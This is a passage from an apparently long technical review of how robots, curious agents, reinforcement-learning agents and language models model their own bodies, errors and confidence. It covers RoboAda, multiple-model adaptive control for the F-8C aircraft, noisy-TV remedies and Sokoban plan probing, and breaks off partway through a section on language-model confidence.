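The arm that learned its sensors' precisions could not infer that its forearm had bent. RoboAda, a system by Zhang and colleagues, does treat a changed body as a possible explanation when a robot stops moving as it did in training. It works alongside a pretrained policy and compares several explanations, including that nothing has changed. The researchers have tested it only in simulation so far, but their experiments show unusually clearly when uncertainty about the body is useful.

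### A good plan on a changed robot

A pretrained policy takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a short run of motor commands, called a chunk. The images don't show that a mug is full or that a joint is weak. If the robot carries out only half of each command, the policy may plan the right route to a basket and still drop a box short of it. *TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy tuned on one robot often behaves differently on another, because of an unknown payload or differences between two copies of the same design.

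Zhang and colleagues argue that in such cases the plan is usually still right and only the commands are wrong. RoboAda therefore keeps the policy unchanged and corrects its commands before they reach the robot. In one simulated episode, a hidden force of 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.6 kg, pulled on the hand whenever it held an object. The robot ran out of time after 280 steps with the policy alone, but finished in 167 with corrected commands.

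### Turning movement into evidence

To find out how the robot now responds, RoboAda uses an inverse model, a neural network trained on the original robot. It takes the robot's measurements of its own position around one time step and returns the command the original robot would have needed to move that way. Zhang and colleagues call this command a hindsight label. For example, if the policy sends a command of 0.8 and the arm moves as the original arm would have moved on 0.4, the label is 0.4. Every step of ordinary work produces a pair of sent command and label, so the robot needs no reward or special test movements.

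For a single arm, RoboAda keeps three hypotheses about each of six axes of hand movement:

| Hypothesis | Predicted label after command x | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged body | x | An intact robot |
| Scaled and offset body | ax + b | A weak motor, or a steady pull |
| State-dependent body | ax + b, where b varies with the robot's state | A load that appears at the grasp |

RoboAda fits the gain a and the offset b by least squares, starting from the values for an unchanged body and giving old data less weight. This gives each fitted hypothesis a normal distribution over a and b, so the robot is uncertain about these values as well as about which hypothesis is right.

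Before a label goes into the fit, each hypothesis has to predict it. The predictions determine a running score L for each hypothesis, which the software updates after every chunk:

new L = 0.6 × old L + 0.25 × (sum of the log-probabilities of the new labels)

The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to e^L. Only predictions of unseen labels count, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight by fitting noise in labels already seen.

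An invented example has two hypotheses with equal starting weights, the unchanged body and a rival that halves every command. The robot sends a command of 1 sixteen times, and every label is 0.5. If labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 under both hypotheses, each label favours the rival by 0.5 in log-probability, and the chunk of sixteen favours it by 8. Multiplying by 0.25 leaves a lead of 2, so the weight of the unchanged body falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. A second chunk with the same evidence raises the lead to 0.6 × 2 + 2 = 3.2 and lowers the weight to about 0.04.

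Without the factor of 0.25, the odds against the unchanged body would have been almost 3,000 to 1 after a single chunk. The factor of 0.6 keeps the lead from ever exceeding 5, however many such chunks arrive, so the robot can revise its estimate fairly quickly when it puts the load down.

### How far to correct

RoboAda then looks for the command with the smallest expected squared error, averaged over the hypotheses. For a planned movement p, the answer is:

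x = Σ π (a(p − b) − c) / Σ π (a² + v)

Each sum runs over the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has weight π, estimated gain a and estimated offset b. The variance of the gain is v, and the covariance of the gain and offset is c. For the unchanged body, a is 1, and b, v and c are 0.

Suppose the plan is 1, and the rival body halves every command with no offset and no doubt about its gain. The formula gives these commands:

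| Weight of the unchanged body | Calculation | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 / 0.925 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.625 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.325 | 1.69 |
| 0 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 2 |

With equal weights, the command stays much closer to 1 than to 2 because wrongly doubling it produces a larger squared error than wrongly leaving it unchanged. Doubling the command makes an intact robot overshoot by 1, a squared error of 1, while sending the planned command unchanged leaves a weakened robot short by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25.

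Uncertainty about the gain itself lowers the command further. In the last row, the robot is sure that its body has changed. If its estimated gain of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25, the variance v is 0.0625 and the command drops from 2 to 0.5 / 0.3125 = 1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the command drops to 1, the same as in the uncorrected plan. A wrong gain does more damage when it multiplies a larger command, so a smaller command is safer.

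Zhang and colleagues describe this as a correction that shrinks where the fitted body is uncertain. That is true of a weakened robot, but the variance always shrinks the command, so it makes the correction larger for a robot that moves too far. If the robot moved 1.5 times as far as commanded, the right command would be 0.67, and a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.6, further from the plan. Whether the robot moves too little or too far, the weight given to the unchanged body and the starting assumption that a is close to 1 keep its commands near the plan.

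### Results in simulation

The main tests used five policies on a standard set of 40 simulated tasks with a single arm. Three map images and instructions directly to commands, and the other two also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The researchers changed the robot in eleven ways that no camera could see. They weakened its response to commands, softened or delayed its controller, added offsets and downward forces, and reduced the torque of single joints. Average success was 27.8% with the policies alone and 62.9% with RoboAda. Cosmos Policy gained the most, going from 25.1% to 73.2%, and π₀ gained the least, going from 28.8% to 55.7%.

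Some of this gain comes from steps that don't depend on the posterior. A test compares commanded and actual motion at different lags, and once it finds a delay, the software skips the out-of-date start of each chunk. Another routine compensates once for the drift in the hand's orientation that built up before the first correction.

The posterior converges on the right values when the change is simple. When the robot carried out 30%, 50% or 70% of each command, the fitted gain reached the true gain within four to six chunks. For changes that a gain, an offset or a delay can describe, the success rate rose from 29.2% to 77.9%, compared with 82.9% for a version given the true values.

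Objects 100 times heavier than they looked were harder. The objects in these tasks normally have a median weight of 23 g, so a typical one now weighed only 2.3 kg. RoboAda raised average success from 59.0% to 72.4%. On a second simulator, with a two-armed robot whose joint targets were off by at most a few degrees, it raised success from 24.9% to 78.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted seven earlier methods to the same interface. The best of them, GrBAL, updates a learned dynamics model by a gradient step after each chunk. On Cosmos Policy, GrBAL succeeded in 52.3% of episodes with a changed robot, compared with 69.6% for RoboAda. With an unchanged robot, RoboAda matched the policy's own 95.0%, while GrBAL lowered it to 81.3%. GrBAL did better than RoboAda in one test, which combined worn joints with badly compensated gravity, scoring 62.5% to RoboAda's 55.0%. None of the seven methods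 was designed for a policy that outputs chunks of commands, so they might do better in their original settings.

### When the uncertainty helps

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran each fitted hypothesis alone and compared it with the weighted combination of all three. They tested the scaled and offset body twice, once with a prior set by hand and once with a prior learned in advance. All results are success rates of Cosmos Policy.

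| | Policy alone | Scaled and offset body, hand-set prior | Scaled and offset body, learned prior | State-dependent body | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven physical changes | 26.7% | 74.9% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Steady offsets in the commands | 72.7% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Zero-mean noise in the commands | 58.9% | 38.3% | 50.9% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| One brief push | 44.0% | 32.8% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

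When the body has actually changed, a robot that keeps rival hypotheses about it does only as well as one that assumes a scaled and offset body, and slightly worse than one that assumes a state-dependent body.

The difference appears when the body has not changed but its movements are noisy. The noise in this test had no consistent direction, so there was nothing lasting to correct. If chance pushes the hand too far left in one chunk, a robot with a single fitted body mistakes this for an offset, and its next commands push right to cancel an offset that doesn't exist. Correcting with any of the three single bodies did 8 to 28 percentage points worse than no correction. The weighted combination, whose weights stayed close to equal, did 4 points better than no correction.

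So the robot's uncertainty about its body helps mainly by preventing false corrections. This matters because a robot at work isn't told whether its errors come from a weak motor or from a few seconds of random noise. It is less clear why the combination beats the untouched policy under pure noise, but the result isn't specific to Cosmos Policy, since the other four policies gained between 2.8 and 8.3 points under the same kinds of noise.

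The push lasted only about five steps. A single fitted body can keep compensating for the push after it ends, while the combination keeps most of its weight on the unchanged body until the push begins. Zhang and colleagues state that only the combination gained here, but they also measured a gain of 4.7 points for the scaled and offset body with a learned prior.

Between the two versions of the scaled and offset body, the learned prior added 12.6 points under noise, and the rival hypotheses then added another 11.9. How firmly a robot believes in its old body before it has any evidence may therefore matter as much as whether it considers alternatives. The experiment doesn't rule out that including the unchanged body at a fixed weight of one third would protect the robot from noise just as well. But fixed weights would make its commands less accurate when the body really changed. If the two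 fitted hypotheses both correctly put the gain at 0.5, for example, giving all three hypotheses a weight of one third produces a command of 1.33 where 2 is needed.

### A body that includes its luggage

Zhang and colleagues define the robot's body as its actuators, its controller and any load it carries, which together turn commands into motion. By this definition, a block of iron becomes part of the body when the gripper closes on it, and the control software is always part of the body. They do not represent the shape of the arm.

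Counting the load as part of the body is reasonable for control, because a block in the hand and a weight strapped to the forearm can both make the arm sag, and the commands have to change either way. But "body" then means anything that affects how a command becomes a movement, so a hand caught on the edge of a table might look much like a weak motor. The posterior also doesn't identify causes. A softer controller and a weaker motor may both appear as a lower gain, so a technician who read a gain of 0.5 from the log would know that the robot was moving half as far as it should, but not why.

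A bent link could go undetected if the software computed the hand's position from joint angles and the old link lengths, because the measured movement would look normal and the labels would match the commands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the robot's own measurements limits what the method can identify.

RoboAda keeps the posterior, and everything else it learns, outside the policy. A policy built on a vision-language model therefore gets no description of the changed body and keeps planning for the old one. If a plan already calls for 80% of the largest possible command and the robot has lost half its strength, the correct command would be 160% of the maximum, which the robot can't send. A policy that received information about the weakness could choose a slower route or use the other arm.

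Cosmos Policy produces a signal that could help detect changes in the robot. With each chunk of actions, it predicts what the camera will see and where the robot will be at the end. When the robot responded weakly to commands, the gap between prediction and outcome was consistently large enough to identify the changed robot in a random pair of episodes at least 97% of the time. For payloads, the rate was 78% to 83%. Cosmos Policy does not use this error, and neither does RoboAda, which must also work with policies that make no such predictions.

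### What the designers fix in advance

RoboAda adapts within a framework that its designers largely fixed in advance. They chose the three hypotheses, gave them equal starting weights, and set the factors of 0.6 and 0.25. For the single arm, they learned four other settings from 1,200 runs on the original robot: the features of its state that the third hypothesis can use, the strength of the prior, the basic noise level of the labels, and the rate at which old data lose their weight. To do this, they replayed the recorded commands on artificial bodies for thousands of chunks. These bodies had offsets, lags, gains between 0.25 and 1.6, and loads that varied with the robot's state. The body stayed the same in 30% of the artificial episodes, so the system also learned when to leave the commands unchanged.

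Zhang and colleagues say that nothing about the change at test time is learned in advance. No data came from the changed robots in the tests, but the artificial bodies covered much the same kinds of change, including the gains of 0.3 and 0.5. Two results suggest that the method doesn't depend on this overlap. It raised average success from 36.3% to 65.1% under faults in friction and gravity compensation that other researchers had designed, and the two-armed robot used no learned priors.

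The researchers list several other limitations. RoboAda can correct only those effects that a change in the commands can undo. It treats each axis separately, so it captures interactions between axes only through the features of the third hypothesis. It also has no guarantee of stability, which would matter on a physical arm, where a mistaken correction could build on itself.

### A method from aircraft control

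The idea of weighting rival models by how well they predict dates from the 1960s. Magill (1965), in *Optimal adaptive estimation of sampled stochastic processes*, proposed an estimator that learns the unknown parameters of a process, and kept the problem manageable by assuming that they take one of a finite set of known values. Athans and Chang (1976), in *Adaptive Estimation and Parameter Identification Using Multiple Model Estimation Algorithm*, explain that a computer runs a bank of Kalman filters, one for each possible set of values, and averages their estimates, weighting each by the posterior probability of its set. Later researchers extended the method from estimation to control, where engineers call it multiple-model adaptive control.

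In 1975, Athans, Greene and colleagues applied this approach to the F-8C, an aircraft that NASA was using to test digital flight control. An aircraft's response to its elevator and rudder varies greatly with speed and altitude, but the design could not rely on sensors to measure either, so the team prepared a separate controller for each of 16 flight conditions. Each controller predicted the next sensor readings and proposed a command. The software then averaged the commands, weighting each by the probability of its flight condition.

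RoboAda averages the errors that a command would cause, whereas the earlier method averages the commands themselves. In the example with equal weights, the earlier method would average the commands of 1 and 2 for the two bodies and send 1.5. RoboAda sends 1.2, which is more cautious.

In simulated flights, the F-8C software found the right condition within about a second. Once the aircraft had settled, however, every model predicted the readings well, and the probability drifted to whichever model had the smallest predicted errors, whether or not it was correct. The aircraft flew almost equally well either way, even when the team left the true condition out of the bank. Athans and colleagues warned that the weights are "not truly posterior probabilities", because a real aircraft never exactly matches any of the models. They advised judging the method by how well the aircraft flies.

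The warning applies to RoboAda too. A worn robot will not exactly match any of the three hypotheses, and the factors of 0.6 and 0.25 deliberately make the weights less certain than Bayes' rule would. A similar drift could occur when the robot barely moves, since all three hypotheses then predict much the same labels. The drift would probably favour the unchanged body, whose predictions have the smallest variance because it has no fitted numbers to be uncertain about. Drifting that way is safer than drifting towards either of the other hypotheses.

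Engineers soon began treating possible damage as a hypothesis. *Reconfigurable flight control via multiple model adaptive control methods* (1991) describes a bank of controllers, each of which assumes a particular combination of working and failed sensors and actuators. It appeared fifteen years before the Cornell robot compared candidate bodies. In another version, which Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997) helped to develop, the software first selects the best of several fixed models, then adjusts another model to the data and switches to it once it predicts better (see the textbook *Adaptive Control*, 2024). RoboAda also combines a fixed model with adjustable ones, but it weights them instead of choosing one.

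Using smaller commands when the gain is uncertain also has a precedent, which control engineers call cautious control. DTU Compute's lecture slides, *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), give the same kind of formula and warn that high uncertainty leads to small commands, which reveal little about the gain, so the uncertainty grows until the controller barely acts. RoboAda is partly protected because the unchanged body keeps pulling the command back towards the plan. Wittenmark's *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (1995) surveys controllers designed to avoid the problem by choosing commands partly for the information they will provide. The Cornell robot chose its test movements for the same reason, whereas RoboAda learns only from movements that the task requires.

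### The four questions

RoboAda has embodied self-precision while it acts, if a carried load counts as part of the body. It is less clear whether it predicts its own precision. Before each label arrives, every hypothesis forecasts a variance for it, and RoboAda gives an error less weight if the forecast variance was large. RoboAda does this during the task, whereas PETS uses its predicted variances to plan but weights errors by them only when it trains between trials. However, RoboAda's forecast combines uncertainty about the fitted parameters with a noise level estimated from past labels. No part of the system predicts that its measurements will be worse in one situation than in another, as a robot does when it gives its camera less weight before entering a dim room.

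| | RoboAda (2026) | F-8C controller (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Yes, how commands become motion, including any load | Yes, how the aircraft responds, but not separately from the air |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes, over three hypotheses and the numbers in them | Yes, as a probability for each flight condition |
| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it limits how far the robot corrects its commands | Yes, it sets each controller's share of the command |
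| Does it predict its own precision? | Partly, as a variance for each label | No, the designers calculated each filter's expected error in advance |

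## Agents that predict their own errors, actions and states

The simulated agent in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* came closer than RoboAda to predicting when it would be unreliable. Before acting, it predicted how wrong its own predictions would be after each possible action. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) called it "self-aware" for this reason. Its self-model is about its own processing rather than the limbs, loads and gaits that the robots modeled.

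### A playroom and two networks

The agent is a sphere in a simulated room, 10 metres square. It can move forwards and backwards and turn on the spot, and it sees through a forward-facing camera. The room contains one or two objects from a set of 16 shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The agent can push or twist any object that is in view and within two metres. It has no task and receives no external reward.

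One neural network, the world model, learns how actions change what the camera sees. In the main version, it receives images from before and after an action and has to work out what the action was. Its loss is low when it gives the true action a high probability:

world-model loss = −ln (probability given to the true action)

In another version, it compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list from the current one and the action. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual lists.

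A separate network, the self-model, receives the two latest images and a possible next action. It predicts the world model's loss at each of the next T steps, as a set of probabilities pᵢ(c) that the loss will fall in each of several ranges c. Training compares these with the range cᵢ in which the loss actually falls:

self-model loss = −(1/T) Σ ln pᵢ(cᵢ)

The agent scores each possible action by its expected loss, Σ c × pᵢ(c), summed over all ranges and steps. It then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly it prefers high scores.

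Suppose that the self-model predicts one step ahead and has three ranges, with losses of 0, 1 and 2. For turning on the spot, it assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.2. For pushing a cone, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the score is 1.5. With β = 1, the agent is about 3.7 times as likely to push the cone as to turn. The score uses only the average loss, so an action certain to produce a loss of 1 gets the same score as one with an even chance of 0 or 2.

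### From moving about to playing

At first the agent mostly moved around, like an agent acting at random, and its world model learned the effects of its own motion. The world model's loss fell, then rose again as the agent began to seek out objects, whose behaviour is much harder to predict. With two objects in the room and a self-model that looked 40 steps ahead, the agent later brought both objects together and played with them. This did not happen when the self-model looked only five steps ahead, or in the version that predicted compressed images.

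| | Random actions | Curious, infers actions | Curious, predicts compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with an object in reach and in view | 0.4% | 61.1% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy for its own forward motion near objects | 90.4% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy for forces on objects | 42.1% | 51.1% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy for twisting forces | 41.3% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Recognising which of 16 shapes is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% | 18.7% |

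For the recognition test, Haber and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to what the networks had learned about images. Training with two objects in the room raised the main version's score to 39.7%, compared with 16.1% for the agent that acted at random. In detecting whether an object was present, the main version and the random agent had the same reported error, 0.92%, although Haber and colleagues write that the curious agents were better at this.

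The random agent spent almost no time near objects, so any strategy that led it to them might have produced similar gains. No comparison agent sought out prediction error without a self-model, so the experiment supports active exploration more strongly than the separate network that predicts error. Being near objects was not enough, though. A curious agent whose image-processing layers stayed frozen at random values had an object in reach 47.9% of the time but inferred the forces correctly in only 33.1% of cases.

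### Predicted error and expected precision

In the version with compressed images, an expected squared error of 4 means a precision of 1/4. The agent also predicts this error at the right time, before the evidence arrives, from its situation and its next action. The robot that gives its camera less weight at the door of a dim room does the same.

The robot attends less to the dim images, whereas the curious agent would be drawn into the room because it expects to predict badly there. Its world model would then learn from those images as much as from any others, because the world model's loss does not include the self-model's prediction. Even PETS weights its errors during training, unlike the "self-aware" agent. The agent's forecast only directs its curiosity, so it is not expected precision in Limanowski and Friston's sense.

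The design is also a concrete example of the regress they describe. For every action the agent considers, the self-model predicts another network's error, but no network predicts the self-model's error. The regress stops there without causing trouble, and the unchecked output is a forecast of error rather than a belief about what the agent is doing.

### Noise that no model can learn

An agent that seeks prediction error may watch a television showing random static forever, because its predictions will always be wrong. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes the case where the television is already on from the case where the agent holds the remote control and creates the noise itself. A good self-model does not protect the agent, because it correctly predicts high error in front of the television every time, which makes the television more attractive.

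One situation in the playroom could trap the agent much as a television would. When the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so no model can infer the force from the images. Haber and colleagues hoped that predicting compressed images would help, but they write that it was unclear whether it fully did. The main version reached 51.1% accuracy on forces, and it is also unclear how much of the remaining error any model could remove.

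Schmidhuber proposed both prediction error as a reward and an early remedy in 1991. The remedy rewards the agent for improvement, measured as the error on an observation before the model learns from it minus the error afterwards. Static offers no lasting improvement, so it should become boring. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, point out that a single noisy observation gives a poor estimate of improvement. They train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can:

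reward = current error − critic's predicted remaining error

Suppose an unfamiliar object produces an error of 3 that practice could reduce to 0.5, while static produces an error of 7.1 that practice could reduce only to 7.0. An agent that seeks raw error prefers the static. If the agent instead subtracts the critic's prediction of the error that would remain after practice, the reward is 2.5 for the object and 0.1 for the static.

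The test uses a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the learnable half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the random half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts in the random half and makes 35,000 moves. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent seeks | Final error |
|---|---|
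| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Cells it has rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's prediction | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. Learning that a cell is unpredictable is easier than learning what a predictable cell shows. Random moves did well partly because the grid has no obstacles and an agent can easily wander into the learnable half. The methods might rank differently in a larger world.

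The critic's output is closer to expected precision than the 2018 self-model's in one respect. The self-model forecasts total error, which combines noise with ignorance, whereas the critic is meant to predict only the error that more data cannot remove. The separation is imperfect because a small network may never learn some patterns that a larger one could, and the critic's prediction includes the resulting error as if it were noise. However, this prediction still affects only the reward.

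Other remedies change what the agent predicts. One uses image features that help infer the agent's action, so it can ignore changes it did not cause. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails when the agent holds the TV's remote control. Another remedy measures novelty by how badly a network imitates a second network with fixed random weights. On the grid, this gave a final error of 2.22 when the networks received the agent's position and 6.84 when they received the pixels. An agent can also seek disagreement in an ensemble, but this requires training several models.

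An agent's improvement at prediction is hard to measure. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes how a network's loss can stay flat or rise while the network is still learning, so a reward based on falling loss would wrongly indicate no progress. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows a different problem for models that learn from their recent input without changing their weights. Measuring improvement requires testing the updated model on an observation it has already seen, and in general these models' prediction errors do not provide that test.

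### Summaries that predict their own future

An agent can also avoid noise by leaving it out of what it predicts. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, studied agents that compress their observations into an internal summary, or latent state, and learn to predict the next summary. With f for the network that makes the summary and g for the one that predicts it, the loss is:

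loss = ‖g(f(current history), action) − f(next history)‖²

The agent adds this to its ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. It uses the prediction only to shape the summary during training, not to choose actions.

The loss has a trivial solution in which f returns the same useless summary for every history, making the prediction perfect. The usual safeguard is to treat the next summary as a fixed target, so that training can improve the prediction without making the target easier to predict. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents this collapse in a simplified linear case. On four simulated bodies, including the half-cheetah, the summaries began with 50 independent dimensions but lost many of them without the safeguard, and the agents earned less reward.

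With the safeguard, self-prediction made learning considerably faster on three of the four bodies, but not on the humanoid. Ni and colleagues then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As the noise grew, agents that predicted their whole next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted their next summary, which could omit the random numbers. But on 20 maze-like tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, predicting the observation worked best, followed by predicting the summary and then by having no prediction task.

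Later work has not settled when self-prediction helps. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with predicting the next observation, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) applies self-prediction to agents that learn from experience as it arrives.

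The simplest version predicts a single summary, without a variance. Some versions that Ni and colleagues tested predict a probability distribution, but the agent does not use the distribution's spread when it acts.

### Networks that become easier to predict

Making the target easier, which Ni and colleagues try to prevent, is the main finding of another experiment. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify inputs and, at the same time, to predict the activity of their own hidden units. For n hidden units with activations a and predictions â, the loss is:

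loss = w₁ × classification loss + (w₂/n) × Σ(â − a)²

Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. These networks are classifiers, so they have no body and take no actions.

The team tested networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, running each design ten times. Self-modelling narrowed the spread of weights in the final layer and lowered the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. A larger w₂ usually strengthened both effects. Accuracy barely changed on most tasks and rose slightly on the reviews. In the two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 hidden units, the largest values of w₂ disrupted learning of the main task.

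A network could lower its self-prediction loss by shrinking its activations. If it halves every activation and every prediction, the squared error falls to a quarter, but the relative error stays the same. Its final layer would then need weights twice as large to give the same answers. Premakumar and colleagues found smaller weights there, so shrinking is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their results. Their comparison networks had no extra task, so predicting something other than itself might simplify a network just as much. Premakumar and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that self-predicting networks would be easier for other agents to predict and so better at cooperating.

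*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of self-knowledge. A self-model has to predict how changes to parts of its own network will affect the network's performance, including changes that nobody has yet tried. The test also checks whether these estimates are well calibrated. This is like testing whether a robot can predict how it would walk with a leg missing before it has lost one.

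### A confidence signal that the agent ignored

In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) gave a small simulated agent a model of its own hidden states and an estimate of its confidence. The agent looks for food and avoids predators. Its network has fast, medium and slow levels, and the self-model predicts their activity five steps ahead.

In the first design, confidence and the other self-monitoring signals were extra inputs that the agent could use or ignore. Across 20 runs, the agent's confidence hardly changed. In one run it stayed near 0.47 for 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002. When Xie changed the confidence value by 0.5, the agent's choice of action stayed practically the same. This may be partly because the training loss contains no term that compares confidence with accuracy.

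Xie then gave the signals a more direct effect on the agent's behavior. Low confidence now increased exploration, and the self-model's forecast went directly into the choice of action. The network also scored how predictable each of its levels was and gave more predictable levels more weight. With scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the level scoring 0.9 would get about two thirds of the total weight.

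| Design | Food eaten per death, in the changing environment |
|---|---|
| Signals the agent can ignore | 0.90 |
| Signals built into the decision | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| No self-monitoring, larger network | 1.18 |

Given how much the 20 runs of each design varied, a gap as large as the one between 0.90 and 1.08 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For the gap between 0.90 and 1.18, the figure is about 1%. The other differences could well be due to chance. Building the signals into decisions may have removed a handicap, but the agent did no better than one without self-monitoring.

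Weighting internal levels by a learned score looks much like precision weighting applied to the agent itself, except that the score measures how predictable a level is rather than how reliable it is. The slow level scores highest because it changes little from step to step. A level that never changed would score even higher but would carry no information about predators.

### A plan that can be read and changed

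Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned to play on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no separate model of the game and no planning procedure. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square.

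The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from those numbers the direction from which the agent will next enter a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". With 32 numbers as input, a probe has only 160 parameters, too few to compute a solution on its own. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Combined, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

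When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan they decoded became more accurate with each round of computation. In some puzzles the plan was at first a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced such plans in a similar network to particular channels that represent upcoming moves, and reported that extra thinking time raised the network's solve rate by 4.7%.

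Bush and colleagues altered these plans to test whether the agent uses them. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows the share of 200 puzzles of each type in which the agent switched to the long solution.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
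|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between random patterns, but the gap is large enough to show that the plans guide behaviour. These results do not show that the agent is ever unsure of its plan. A probe can assign a probability to each direction, but this measures how clearly the probe can decode the direction from the network, which may differ from any confidence the agent has.

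### Predicting one's actions without representing oneself

The plan consists of facts about squares, such as "entered from the left". The researchers found no part of it that represents the agent itself. The agent even forms plans for boards from which its own piece is missing. One could therefore argue that it models the solution to a puzzle rather than itself, and that the same plan would describe any competent player's moves.

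But the arrows are correct only if this agent goes on to make those moves, and changing the arrows changes what it does. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines self-modelling as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics, which an agent can use to try out behaviour internally. Under this definition, the model doesn't need a variable that represents the agent. Requiring one would also exclude most of the robots in earlier sections, since a table of link lengths has no entry that represents the robot itself.

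Another objection is that a plan that makes itself come true is an intention rather than a model, because a model should be able to be wrong about its subject. But the Sokoban plan can be wrong, since it often lacks a necessary arrow and improves with more computation. The objection would also fail under active inference, which treats a prediction of one's own movement as the cause of that movement.

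So the plan is a self-model in the modest sense that it represents the agent's own behaviour. A variable for the agent would add a distinction between the agent and others, which isn't needed on a board with one player. With two players, the agent would need to represent which of them will enter a square, much as the humanoid had to find its own outline beside another body. Language models that predict their own answers could be tested for the same distinction.

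The "self" in self-predictive representations has an even weaker meaning. It means that the agent's current summary can be used to predict its next one, whatever the summary describes. For the half-cheetah, the summary mostly describes the agent's own body, while in a maze it may mostly describe the maze.

### The four questions

The 2018 agent models its own errors, but most of those errors are soon about objects. It is uncertain about its body only while it is learning how it moves, so it has at most a brief and partial form of embodied self-precision.

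| | Curious agent (2018) | Latent self-prediction (2024) | Self-modelling classifiers (2024) | Sokoban agent (2025) | Xie's agent, signals built in (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it model its own body or behaviour? | Its own errors, including errors about its movement | Partly, mixed with the world | No, its own activations | Yes, its future moves | No, its own internal states |
| Does it represent uncertainty about the model? | Yes, as expected error | Only in some versions | No | None found | Partly, as confidence and predictability scores |
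| Does the uncertainty change what it infers or does? | Yes, it seeks out high expected error | No | No | No | Yes, though with no clear benefit |
| Does it predict its own precision? | Partly, but it does not weight evidence by the prediction | No | No | No | Partly, but it scores predictability, not accuracy |

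## What language models know about themselves without a body

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it can answer questions about itself in words. A text-only model has no limbs whose position it could be unsure of, so it cannot have embodied self-precision. It may still be uncertain about itself in other ways. Engineers now also use language models to control robots.

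### Confidence that affects whether a model answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. Showing that these estimates affect what a model does is harder. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for such an effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each.

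The models first had to pick one of the four. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of the chosen answer can serve as its confidence. GPT-4o's probabilities were much too extreme, so the researchers corrected them by dividing the underlying scores by 4.1, a value fitted on other questions. In a choice between two options, this turns 99% into about 75%. After the correction, confidence differed from accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. The correction hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence, so that ranking came from the model. Singh found much the same in the ANYmal model, whose disagreement ranked its errors well but was far too small.

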